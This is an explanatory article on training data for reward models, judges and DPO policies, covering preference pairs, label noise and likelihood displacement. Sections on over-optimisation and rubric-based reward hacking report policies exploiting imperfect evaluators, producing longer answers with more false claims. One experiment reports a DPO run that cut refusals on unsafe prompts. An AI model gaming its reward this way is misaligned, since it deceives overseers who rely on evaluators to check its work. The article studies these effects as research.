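# Whether evaluators and the policies they oversee should be trained on different data

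## Evaluators, policies and the data each is trained on

Companies that build large language models train policies, which answer questions, write code or operate software, and evaluators, which score that work, explain its faults or watch for behaviour the developers do not want. Both learn from examples, and because good examples are expensive, developers often use the same collection for both. Some researchers doubt that this is wise, because they suspect that the best examples for teaching a model to judge answers differ from the best examples for teaching a model to give them.

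The *policy* is the model that a developer is training to act or answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the rule assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. An *evaluator* is any model that assesses what a policy produces. Four types matter here. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on one or more responses. It can also explain its reasoning, which *CompassJudger-2* (2025) stresses as an advantage over returning only a number. A *critic* writes out what is wrong with a response. A *monitor* watches a policy after deployment and flags unwanted behaviour. These types overlap. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, counts monitoring autonomous agents among a judge's ordinary jobs,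 along with scoring other models' outputs and labelling data.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Much of the research on this question trains models on *preference pairs*. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. The label may come from a person or from another model, and it only ranks the responses relative to each other. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that both responses can be wrong and a model can still learn from the comparison.

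Labels are also noisy, because people disagree and slip. The usual way to describe the noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams from their results. It gives each response a hidden quality score r and sets the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

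The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. This is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article, and there are four responses. A is accurate and concise. B is accurate but slightly wordy. C misses the main point, and D summarises some other article. Let their true qualities be 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 and 0. Four responses make six possible pairs:

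| Pair | Quality gap | Chance that a labeller prefers the better response |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 55% |
| C and D | 0.5 | 62% |
| B and C | 1.3 | 79% |
| A and C | 1.5 | 82% |
| B and D | 1.8 | 86% |
| A and D | 2.0 | 88% |

A against B is a *near-tie*, and a single label on it is barely more reliable than a coin toss. A against D is a *clear contrast*. In real data nobody knows the true qualities, so researchers estimate the quality gap with a separate scorer, such as a strong judge or an existing reward model. That estimate is the pair's *external margin*.

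Real labels are about as noisy as the table suggests. If two labellers chose independently by the Bradley-Terry rule, they would agree on A against B about half the time and on A against D about 79% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labellers who produced the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

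### Two routes from pairs to a policy

The older route has two stages. A developer first fits a reward model to the pairs, adjusting it so that it scores the preferred response above the rejected one. For each pair, training tries to shrink the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function and r is now the reward model's own score. Reinforcement learning follows, often with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO shifts the policy's probabilities towards the kind of response that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. They measure the distance by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues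 (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain one reason for the penalty: it stops the policy from straying too far from the sort of response on which the reward model is accurate.

Their own contribution was a shorter route, direct preference optimization or DPO. They started from the policy that would be optimal under the penalised objective and worked backwards to the reward that it must be optimising. That reward contains a term that is very hard to compute, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a score that anyone can read off the policy's own probabilities:

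implicit score = β × log(π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt))

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this score into the reward-model loss in place of r and trains the policy directly on the pairs. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. A pair's *implicit margin* is the difference between the implicit scores of its two responses. This margin determines how strongly each pair changes the policy. It can differ greatly from the external margin, because the policy may strongly favour the worse response. DPO remains in use. For example, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate DPO datasets for two models in the same family.

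With PPO, the labelled pairs train only the evaluator, which is a reward model, and the policy learns from prompts and the evaluator's scores. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs. A claim that policies learn best from clear contrasts therefore applies mainly to DPO and related methods. For PPO, the corresponding question is which pairs produce a reward model worth optimising against.

A reward model can also be used without further training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The qualities a reward model needs depend partly on how it is used. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, is a strong signal of how well a model will do at best-of-N. For PPO, accuracy on the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the training set-up.

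### What "different data" can mean

Training an evaluator and a policy on different data may mean using different prompts. The evaluator learns from answers to one set of prompts, and the policy trains on another.

The proposal may instead mean training the two models on different pairs of responses to the same prompts. For the news-summary prompt, the developer would train the evaluator on A against B and the policy on A against D. Arguments about near-ties and clear contrasts concern this choice.

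The data may also differ in where the responses or labels come from. *On-policy* data consist of responses that the policy itself produced, while *off-policy* data come from other sources, such as other models or human writers. Lambert notes that, for preference data, people use "on-policy" more loosely, to cover responses from the current family of models. Labels can also come from different sources. For example, a developer might pay people to label the evaluator's pairs and then use the evaluator to label the policy's.

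Actual projects tend to change several of these at once. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of creative writing, the judge is trained on pairs of human-written stories labeled by a larger, fixed evaluator. The policy is then trained with a form of DPO on pairs of its own new stories, written to different prompts and labeled by the judge. Because the prompts, responses and labels all differ between the two models, one cannot tell from the result alone which difference made such an arrangement do well or badly.

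### How InstructGPT and Llama 3 divided their data

Ouyang and colleagues used PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts, a fifth written by labellers and the rest by customers, and ran PPO on about 31,000, all from customers. The mix of tasks was similar in both. For each reward-model prompt, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the team dropped ties. The PPO prompts had no human labels. Most of the responses that labellers compared came from earlier versions of the policy trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and some came from versions already trained with PPO. The reward model therefore learned largely from responses from a weaker policy than the one it went on to score.

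Two years later Meta chose DPO for its Llama 3 models but also trained a reward model, which it used to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses for supervised training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company ran six rounds of this process. Annotators compared responses from two different models and graded their preference on four levels, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data it had gathered so far. For DPO it used mainly the newest batches, because those came from the best recent models and so were closer to what the current policy would write. For both, Meta kept only the pairs in the top two grades and discarded pairs of similar responses.

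Meta divided its data by age, not by margin. It removed near-ties from both the evaluator's data and the policy's, and OpenAI had also discarded the pairs that its labellers could not separate. These choices are only mild evidence against the idea that evaluators need close pairs, since a developer may drop them simply because their labels are unreliable.

### The claimed conflict

One argument for separate data is that evaluators and policies have different purposes. An evaluator has to rank whatever responses it is given, including ones that differ only slightly. It therefore seems to need data with wide *coverage*, which is the share of the prompts and responses met in use that the data represent, and *diversity*, which is variety in sources, styles and kinds of error. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) also recommend a wide range of comparisons in which the two responses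 differ moderately in reward. They compare this to chess, where an observer learns little about either player's ability from a match between a world champion and a beginner. On that view, paying someone to compare a very good response with a very poor one is nearly a waste, because the result is rarely in doubt.

A policy, by contrast, mainly has to learn which direction to move in. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 8-billion-parameter model improved even though neither smaller model was stronger than it. On a set of 11 benchmarks, it matched Tülu 3, an open model trained from the same starting point with data that relied on much stronger models. Geng and colleagues conclude that once the preferred response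 meets a fairly low standard, the policy's gain depends mainly on the size of the quality gap between the two responses. By that reasoning, A and D make an excellent pair for training a policy.

If both arguments hold, a dataset that suits one model will serve the other poorly. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a dataset that produced strong DPO policies but worse reward models than randomly chosen pairs did. Other findings fit the idea less well. Shen and colleagues recommend moderate gaps, not minimal ones, and *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that labels on very similar responses tend to be noisy and expensive, which is a problem for evaluators too. Policies also need coverage. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that a policy's data must include enough high-quality responses, however clear the preferences are. *Difficulty-Based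 Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that a single rule for picking difficult pairs worked well for both reward models and DPO policies.

The dispute matters for oversight because people cannot read everything a policy produces and rely on evaluators to check much of it. As training removes a policy's crude faults, the faults that remain are harder to see. An evaluator trained only on pairs like A and D may still catch the crude faults but miss a C that reads like an A. This risk is greater during reinforcement learning, because the policy moves towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

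Separate datasets are an expensive precaution, however. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. Training both models on one dataset may weaken the policy or its evaluator, but a developer who buys a second dataset may get no benefit from it.

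## What an evaluator learns from a comparison

Whether an evaluator needs near-ties depends on how much it can learn from them. According to standard statistics, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns most from pairs that fall between the closest and the most lopsided.

### How much information one pair carries

Suppose a reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. In a neural reward model, the features are the inputs to the final layer, and the weights are that layer's weights. For a pair of responses A and B, let x be A's features minus B's, and let p be the probability the model assigns to a labeller preferring A. If the labeller prefers A, a training step moves the weights in the direction of x, in proportion to 1 − p. If the labeller prefers B, the weights move in the opposite direction,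 in proportion to p. The weights therefore move more when the model assigned a lower probability to the labeller's choice.

When the model's probabilities are right, labellers choose A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. With a single feature, the average squared step is then

p(1 − p)² x² + (1 − p)p² x² = p(1 − p) x²

Statisticians call this the pair's Fisher information. It adds up over pairs, and with many pairs the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weight. With one feature whose true weight is 1, three pairs compare as follows:

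| Feature difference | Chance that the better response wins | Information | Pairs needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 | about 10,100 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | about 230 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | about 1,130 |

An evaluator learns little from comparing two nearly equal responses, because they hardly differ in the feature whose weight it is trying to learn. It also learns little when one response is far better, because the label is easy to predict. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes the same effect in a different learning algorithm, where the update shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. A comparison is most informative when the rewards differ by about 2.4, where labellers choose the better response roughly eleven times in twelve.

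In the example of the four news summaries, if quality were the only feature, the information would be 0.42 for the accurate summary paired with the summary of the wrong article (a gap of 2.0), and only 0.01 for the two good summaries (a gap of 0.2). The pair that looked best for training a policy would also be far better for training the evaluator, so the case for near-ties needs a different argument. This result makes Meta's choice to drop close pairs from its Llama 3 reward-model data look less odd, and wide margins do help reward models in some experiments.

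### Useful and useless near-ties

When responses differ on more than one feature, a comparison that splits labellers evenly can still show how they weigh one feature against another. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, each with a true weight of 1, and response A is 3 units more accurate than B but 3 units less brief. The difference is (3, −3), so the scores tie and labellers split evenly. If the weights were instead 1.2 and 0.8, A would lead by 3.6 − 2.4 = 1.2, and labellers would prefer it 77% of the time. A few dozen labels are enough to tell 77% from 50%.

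With several features, the information is the matrix p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The pair's information about any one direction in the space of weights is p(1 − p) times the square of x's component in that direction. For the trade-off between the two features, this is 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, ten times the best value in the table above. For the direction in which both weights rise together, it is zero, because the responses still tie when both weights double.

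Two responses that differ by (0.1, −0.1) also tie, but with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 labellers would prefer A only 51% of the time, and the information about the trade-off is 0.005, or 900 times less. These responses are nearly identical, so their labels are mostly due to chance.

A near-tie is therefore worth labeling when the responses differ a lot in ways that cancel out and the model doesn't yet know how people weigh those differences. An example is an accurate but dry summary paired with a lively one that contains a small error. Two paraphrases of the same summary would not be worth labeling, nor would the hundredth comparison of the same trade-off. A small external margin can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the difference in total quality.

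Shen and colleagues used this reasoning to choose which pairs to label. Their *D-optimal* rule selects the batch whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the batch leaves any direction untested, so the rule favours varied batches as well as informative individual pairs. They compared it with seven alternatives, including choosing the pairs that the current reward model rated closest to 50–50 and choosing those with the largest predicted gap. The responses came from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of humans. The team measured how well each new reward model ranked 500 responses per test prompt and how good its top choice was. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also counts earlier data performed best and varied least from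 run to run.

The rule that selected only for 50–50 pairs improved most when Shen and colleagues included comparisons between responses to different prompts. The calculation above suggests a likely reason. Answers with similar scores are often similar in other ways if they respond to the same question, but they can have little else in common if they respond to different questions.

All this takes the features as given, but sometimes the features are the problem. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test for reward models, gives the example of two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ by one word. One correctly says "superposition" and the other wrongly says "entanglement". One reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. People who know physics would see a clear difference, but the model's features barely reflected it. With these features, the formula gives the pair almost no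 value. In practice the pair may be very useful, because training also changes the layers that produce the features. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the features being informative to begin with.

### When the labeller has a bias

Developers increasingly get labels from language-model judges, and a judge's biases can make a pair of responses look more informative than it is. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the gap between a judge's scores for two responses as the human score gap plus a bias term with its own unknown weights. The learner has to estimate both the human score gap and the bias from the judge's labels and a smaller set of human labels.

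Suppose the judge values accuracy as people do but adds a bonus of unknown size for length. If the more accurate response is also longer in every pair, and by the same amount, you can't tell from the judge's labels how much of its preference comes from accuracy. With one feature and one bias, the information left about the weight people give the feature is A − C²/D, where A is the information about the feature taken alone, D is the same quantity for the bias, and C measures how far the two vary together. If they always vary in proportion, C²/D equals A and no information is left. If length favours the more accurate response in half the pairs and the less accurate one in the other half, C is close to zero and almost no information is lost.

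Checking the judge beforehand doesn't solve this, because a judge may match human opinion on average over an ordinary sample only because its errors cancel. Selecting "informative" pairs changes the sample, and the errors may no longer cancel. Du and colleagues therefore choose pairs by the information that remains after allowing for bias, giving more weight to the errors that would most change the resulting policy. They tested this method with 17 judges and 15 labelling budgets on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. It cut mean regret by 29.1% compared with a matched method that ignored the bias. Regret here measures how far the policy implied by the learned reward departs from the one implied by human preferences. They also show that with a poor estimate of the bias, their method can do worse than the one that ignores it.

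### Coverage and shortcuts

Coverage matters partly because the model must weigh several features. A thousand pairs that all differ by (3, −3) in accuracy and brevity determine the trade-off between those two very precisely, but give no information about how much either matters relative to any other feature.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a different reason. It proves that if no single score per response can explain people's preferences, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward model depends on which responses the developer sampled, however many labels there are. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three responses appear equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If B appears far more often than the others, nearly every pair includes B, and the fit places A above B and B above C. It then predicts that people choose A over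 C 84% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time.

Diversity also protects against *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what anyone wants to measure. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in EmoPrefer-V2, a dataset in which people choose the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A simple classifier whose only input was which of seven models wrote each description scored 65.5 out of 100 on an accuracy measure. A trained judge with 7 billion parameters that read the descriptions scored 66.5. A classifier given only the descriptions' lengths scored 56.1.

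The shortcut works because every pair compares two different models, and some models win far more often than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. Always picking the model with the better record matches the human label on 66% of pairs. The judges didn't know which model wrote each text, but a basic classifier identified the model from word counts 99.5% of the time.

On the 552 pairs where people preferred the description from the usually weaker model, trained judges scored between 20 and 42, well below the 50 or so expected from guessing. Judges that had never seen the training labels did little better, so the dataset isn't the only cause. The judges also seem to favor some of the same styles as the annotators. Yang and colleagues also trained a judge whose main score could not track a description's length or which model wrote it, and its performance fell almost to chance. They concede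 that this may have removed real signs of quality too, since some models write better descriptions.

The dataset is small and covers a narrow subject, but the pattern is easy to recreate. A developer who wants an easy way to get clear contrasts can take the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model. The labels will mostly be right, but an evaluator can predict them by recognising the strong model's style. Authorship and quality are correlated, so the labels can't separate them. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the sources so that both models in each pair win equally often.

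Liu, Yao and colleagues raised the same objection to tests of reward models. For most of their benchmark, RM-Bench, they had one model write both the right and wrong answers, and they produced each answer in short, long and formatted versions. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, a leading reward model of 2024 picked the right one 46.6% of the time. In one example, a longer version of a wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat scored higher than the correct answer.

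### How developers build hard pairs

One remedy is to take good responses from the weaker of two models and bad responses from the stronger, reversing their usual roles. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model for NVIDIA's models of the same name on 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 came from two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, after the team dropped the HelpSteer3 pairs that annotators had rated as similar. For the rest, they paired the weaker model's answer to a prompt with the stronger model's answer to a slightly altered, off-topic version of it. The stronger model's answer reads well but doesn't address the original prompt. The team had also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, without success.

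In such a pair, the bad response is ahead on fluency and behind on relevance, like the difference of (3, −3), so the label forces the reward model to weigh one against the other. It also stops the reward model from always preferring the stronger writer. If all 82,000 pairs followed this recipe, however, preferring the weaker writer would become the new shortcut, which is a good reason to mix them with ordinary comparisons. How much the reversal helped is unknown, because the team's published comparisons vary the underlying language model and keep the data recipe fixed. In those comparisons, style had less influence on larger reward models.

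Another approach is to look for pairs similar to those the evaluator already gets wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and trained eight reward models on a curated 26 million. In the early rounds, people carefully labelled a small set of pairs, and the team tested the current reward model on it. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer as its confidence rose, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

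This differs from selecting near-ties. A reward model that gives the right answer a probability of 2% is confident, and the pair would look nearly worthless by Fisher information, because that formula assumes the model's probabilities are about right. If they are badly wrong, the label produces a training step close to the maximum size. Finding such pairs requires trustworthy labels, so the method starts with human labels.

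The Skywork team's experiments suggest that much of the improvement came from reliable labels. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the initial model. In a test on the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over plain machine labelling. None of these figures isolates the benefit of retrieving pairs where the reward model fails. In a further comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who had guidelines, search engines and other tools added 3.2. Hard pairs are of little use if labellers can't tell which response is better, but more careful labelling seems to resolve much of that difficulty.

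The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard cases, where style favours the wrong answer. An earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 49.3%. Sensitivity to style evidently came from the older data and methods rather than from a fixed limit of reward models.

When software can check answers, the labels on near-ties need not be noisy. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained ToolRM, a family of judges for models that call software tools. They took tasks from seven datasets, collected answers from five models, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely its tool calls matched a reference. They used the gap between two answers' scores as the external margin. They then chose 30,000 pairs, balanced across datasets and the whole range of margins, favoring tasks that needed many calls and settings. Accuracy on their test was 71.87%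 with these pairs and 67.24% with randomly chosen ones.

That comparison changed the mix of datasets, the range of margins and the difficulty of the tasks together, so it can't show that including small margins helped. Difficulty probably accounts for part of the drop, because average task complexity fell from 5.83 to 4.43 under random selection. Accuracy also peaked at 30,000 pairs and declined at 40,000, which Li and colleagues attribute to the easier tasks needed to fill the larger set.

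A reward model can also learn from differences between models without any labels of quality. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained their POLAR models to recognise which responses came from the same policy. Each example contains two responses from one policy and one from another, with the policies drawn from a large and varied pool, and the reward model must give the pair from the same policy the higher score. They then fine-tuned the reward models on human rankings. In use, a POLAR model scores a new response by its similarity to a reference answer.

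The reference answer determines which style counts as good in POLAR's training, and any policy in the pool may have written that answer. The training therefore doesn't reward a fixed preference for one policy's style. This distinguishes it from the shortcut that Yang and colleagues warn about, although the two look alike at first sight. For the human rankings, annotators ranked three responses from the same policy, so authorship couldn't help to predict the order.

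Dou and colleagues tested the reward models by using them to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that initially averaged 56.49 on 20 benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average rose to 63.18 using the full method and 60.76 without the authorship stage. With a smaller reward model, the averages were 62.60 and 59.45. Leaving out that stage made much less difference on tests of agreement with human preferences. Exposure to many policies seems to have helped mainly once a policy began to optimise against the reward model and produce responses unlike those in the labelled data.

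### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Optimisation also changes which of a reward model's errors matter. As a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, its score keeps rising, but the true quality of its responses may level off and then fall. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it stems mainly from the reward model's failure to distinguish excellent responses from very good ones.

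Their argument starts from the penalised objective described earlier. The policy that maximises it gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β). Suppose each response's score is its percentile among the original policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of responses receives 63% of the new policy's probability, and the bottom half receives less than 1%. Because the new policy almost never produces poor responses, mistakes in ranking them hardly matter.

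Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for the true quality that results from a given pattern of errors. Applied to a few patterns, it gives these average true percentiles:

| Error in the reward model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order of the worst tenth reversed | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Order of the best tenth reversed | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Order of all but the best tenth reversed | 0.64 | 0.97 |
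| Worst 1% scored above everything else | 0.81 | 0.60 |

With an accurate reward model, β = 0.1 gives about as much selection as best-of-9, and β = 0.02 about as much as best-of-49. The results support the argument under strong optimisation, where a reward model that orders only the top tenth correctly does almost as well as a perfect one, and one that is wrong only about the top tenth does visibly worse. Under mild optimisation, accuracy in the middle of the range matters far more, because the policy still produces many ordinary responses.

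The last row, which is not among the cases that Zhang and colleagues plot, calls for a qualification. The most damaging errors occur when the reward model scores a few terrible responses as superb. An evaluator therefore has to be accurate among the responses that *it* scores highest, and some of those may be bad. Training only on close comparisons between excellent answers would not address this weakness. Fluent, off-topic responses like those in the Nemotron-Cascade data address it more directly, though they are clearly worse than the responses they are compared with.

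Excellent responses are also scarce. The policy rarely writes them before training, and if the developer takes them from a stronger model, the reward model may learn that model's style. Zhang and colleagues replace the learned score with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so style that no criterion mentions adds nothing to it. To refine a rubric, they show a language model two good responses and ask it to turn the differences between them into new criteria.

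They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on rubrics refined in different ways and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger model. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set came from a wider group of strong models.

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
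| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Better pairs helped in all three areas, and so did more of them. Diversity added three points in health and one or less elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used one language model, GPT-4.1, both to write the rubrics and to judge the winners, so that a mismatch in preferences couldn't confuse the result. The win rates therefore measure agreement with GPT-4.1, not with people. Scores on separate professional benchmarks in health and finance, which use criteria written by experts, mostly rose in the same order.

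Later work found that policies exploit rubrics too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall in true quality when a rubric-trained policy is tested outside its training material. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Across nearly 13,000 rubric criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for including something. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria about what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and contained more false claims, although the study doesn't establish that the rubrics caused this. Refining a rubric on two excellent responses is unlikely to correct the imbalance in the criteria, because neither response would contain many of the faults the rubric should forbid.

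## What a policy learns from a comparison

DPO applies the reward-model loss to a score computed from the policy's own probabilities, so much of the arithmetic for evaluators also applies to policies. One important difference is that a policy's probabilities must add up to one, whereas a reward model's scores can all rise or fall by the same amount without consequence. When training lowers the probability of one response, it therefore raises the probability of others, including responses that appear in no pair.

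### The DPO gradient

Let m be a pair's implicit margin, meaning the implicit score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(m). Rafailov and colleagues differentiate it to find how a training step changes the policy. The parameters move in proportion to

β × σ(−m) × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

Here ∇ log π(response) is the direction in parameter space that raises that response's log-probability fastest. The first term in the bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up, and the second pushes the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.88 if the policy favours the rejected response by 2, 0.5 if the margin is zero, 0.12 if the policy favours the chosen response by 2, and 0.02 if it does so by 4. A pair the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly changes the policy.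 Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy can degenerate without this weight.

The formula does not include the external margin. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference copy, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. At the first step, a pair of good summaries of a news article therefore counts as much as a pair in which one summary is good and the other describes the wrong article.

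The external margin still matters because it determines how reliable the labels are. Labellers prefer the better of the two good summaries 55% of the time, so in 100 such pairs, 55 labels push the policy towards the better summary and 45 push it away, a net of 10. For the good summary and the irrelevant one, the split is 88 to 12, a net of 76. With only one label per pair, the loss also keeps falling as the policy's own margin grows, so a policy that trains for long enough becomes confident even about pairs on which labellers are almost evenly split.

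### How the chosen response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability falls from −40 to −50 while the rejected one's falls from −42 to −80. With β at 0.1, the implicit margin rises from 0 to 2.8 and the loss falls, although the policy is now less likely to write the response people preferred. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement* and traces it to pairs whose responses are too similar.

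A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and has another list for each word it might write next. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and words with higher totals are more probable. Suppose the lists have two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). If DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never" and only the hidden state can change, the hidden state moves in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, −1), so it moves towards agreement as well as away from emphasis.

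| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 1.3% | 24% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.3% | 46% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.04% | 70% |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never" at every step, as the loss requires, yet "Yes" ends up as the most likely answer. What the two negative words have in common cancels out in the subtraction, so the update does nothing to preserve it. If the rejected word had been "Yes" instead of "Never", the first steps would have made "No" more likely.

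Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

One way to measure the similarity of longer responses is to add up the policy's hidden states over each response and compare the totals. In one experiment, three models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from a public dataset. The more similar the two responses in a group's pairs were by this measure, the more probability the chosen responses lost. In the least similar groups, the chosen responses gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

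Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts and trained the model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a small reward model chose between them. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the rate instead. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction tuning, where the probability tends to go to other acceptable answers.

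These results are evidence against training a policy on pairs of similar responses, but not against training it on pairs of nearly equal quality. A dry, accurate summary and a lively one with a small error may be equally good overall without being alike. Pairs of paraphrases are of little use to either the policy or the evaluator. The two models' needs probably conflict over pairs that differ by one crucial word, such as the explanations of Schrödinger's cat that used "superposition" and "entanglement". An evaluator has to learn that distinction, but DPO on the same pair may make the correct explanation less likely.

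### The delta learning hypothesis

If the update depends on the difference between two responses, a policy might improve by learning from a pair in which both are poor. Geng and colleagues' *delta learning hypothesis* is that some pairs improve a policy beyond the quality of the chosen response, even when imitating that response would not help.

In their simplest test, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. With DPO, the model learned whether to write more or fewer headings and went far beyond the examples. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two to three lowered the average to 1.1, while training on pairs with three headings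 on each side left the original average almost unchanged.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each weak teacher can be thought of as a mixture of the correct answer and its own errors. If the better teacher contains 0.5 units of the correct answer and the worse one 0.3, subtracting them leaves 0.2 units of the correct answer, plus the difference between their errors. With many dimensions, those errors are unlikely to align with the student's own, so the student improves if training stops before it learns them too.

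For a realistic test, "The Delta Learning Hypothesis" built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, always preferring the larger model's response. GPT-4o rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5. Policies improved as the average gap in ratings between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further gain. Training on responses from the 3-billion-parameter model, preferred over those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raised the policy's average score from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on Tülu 3's own data.

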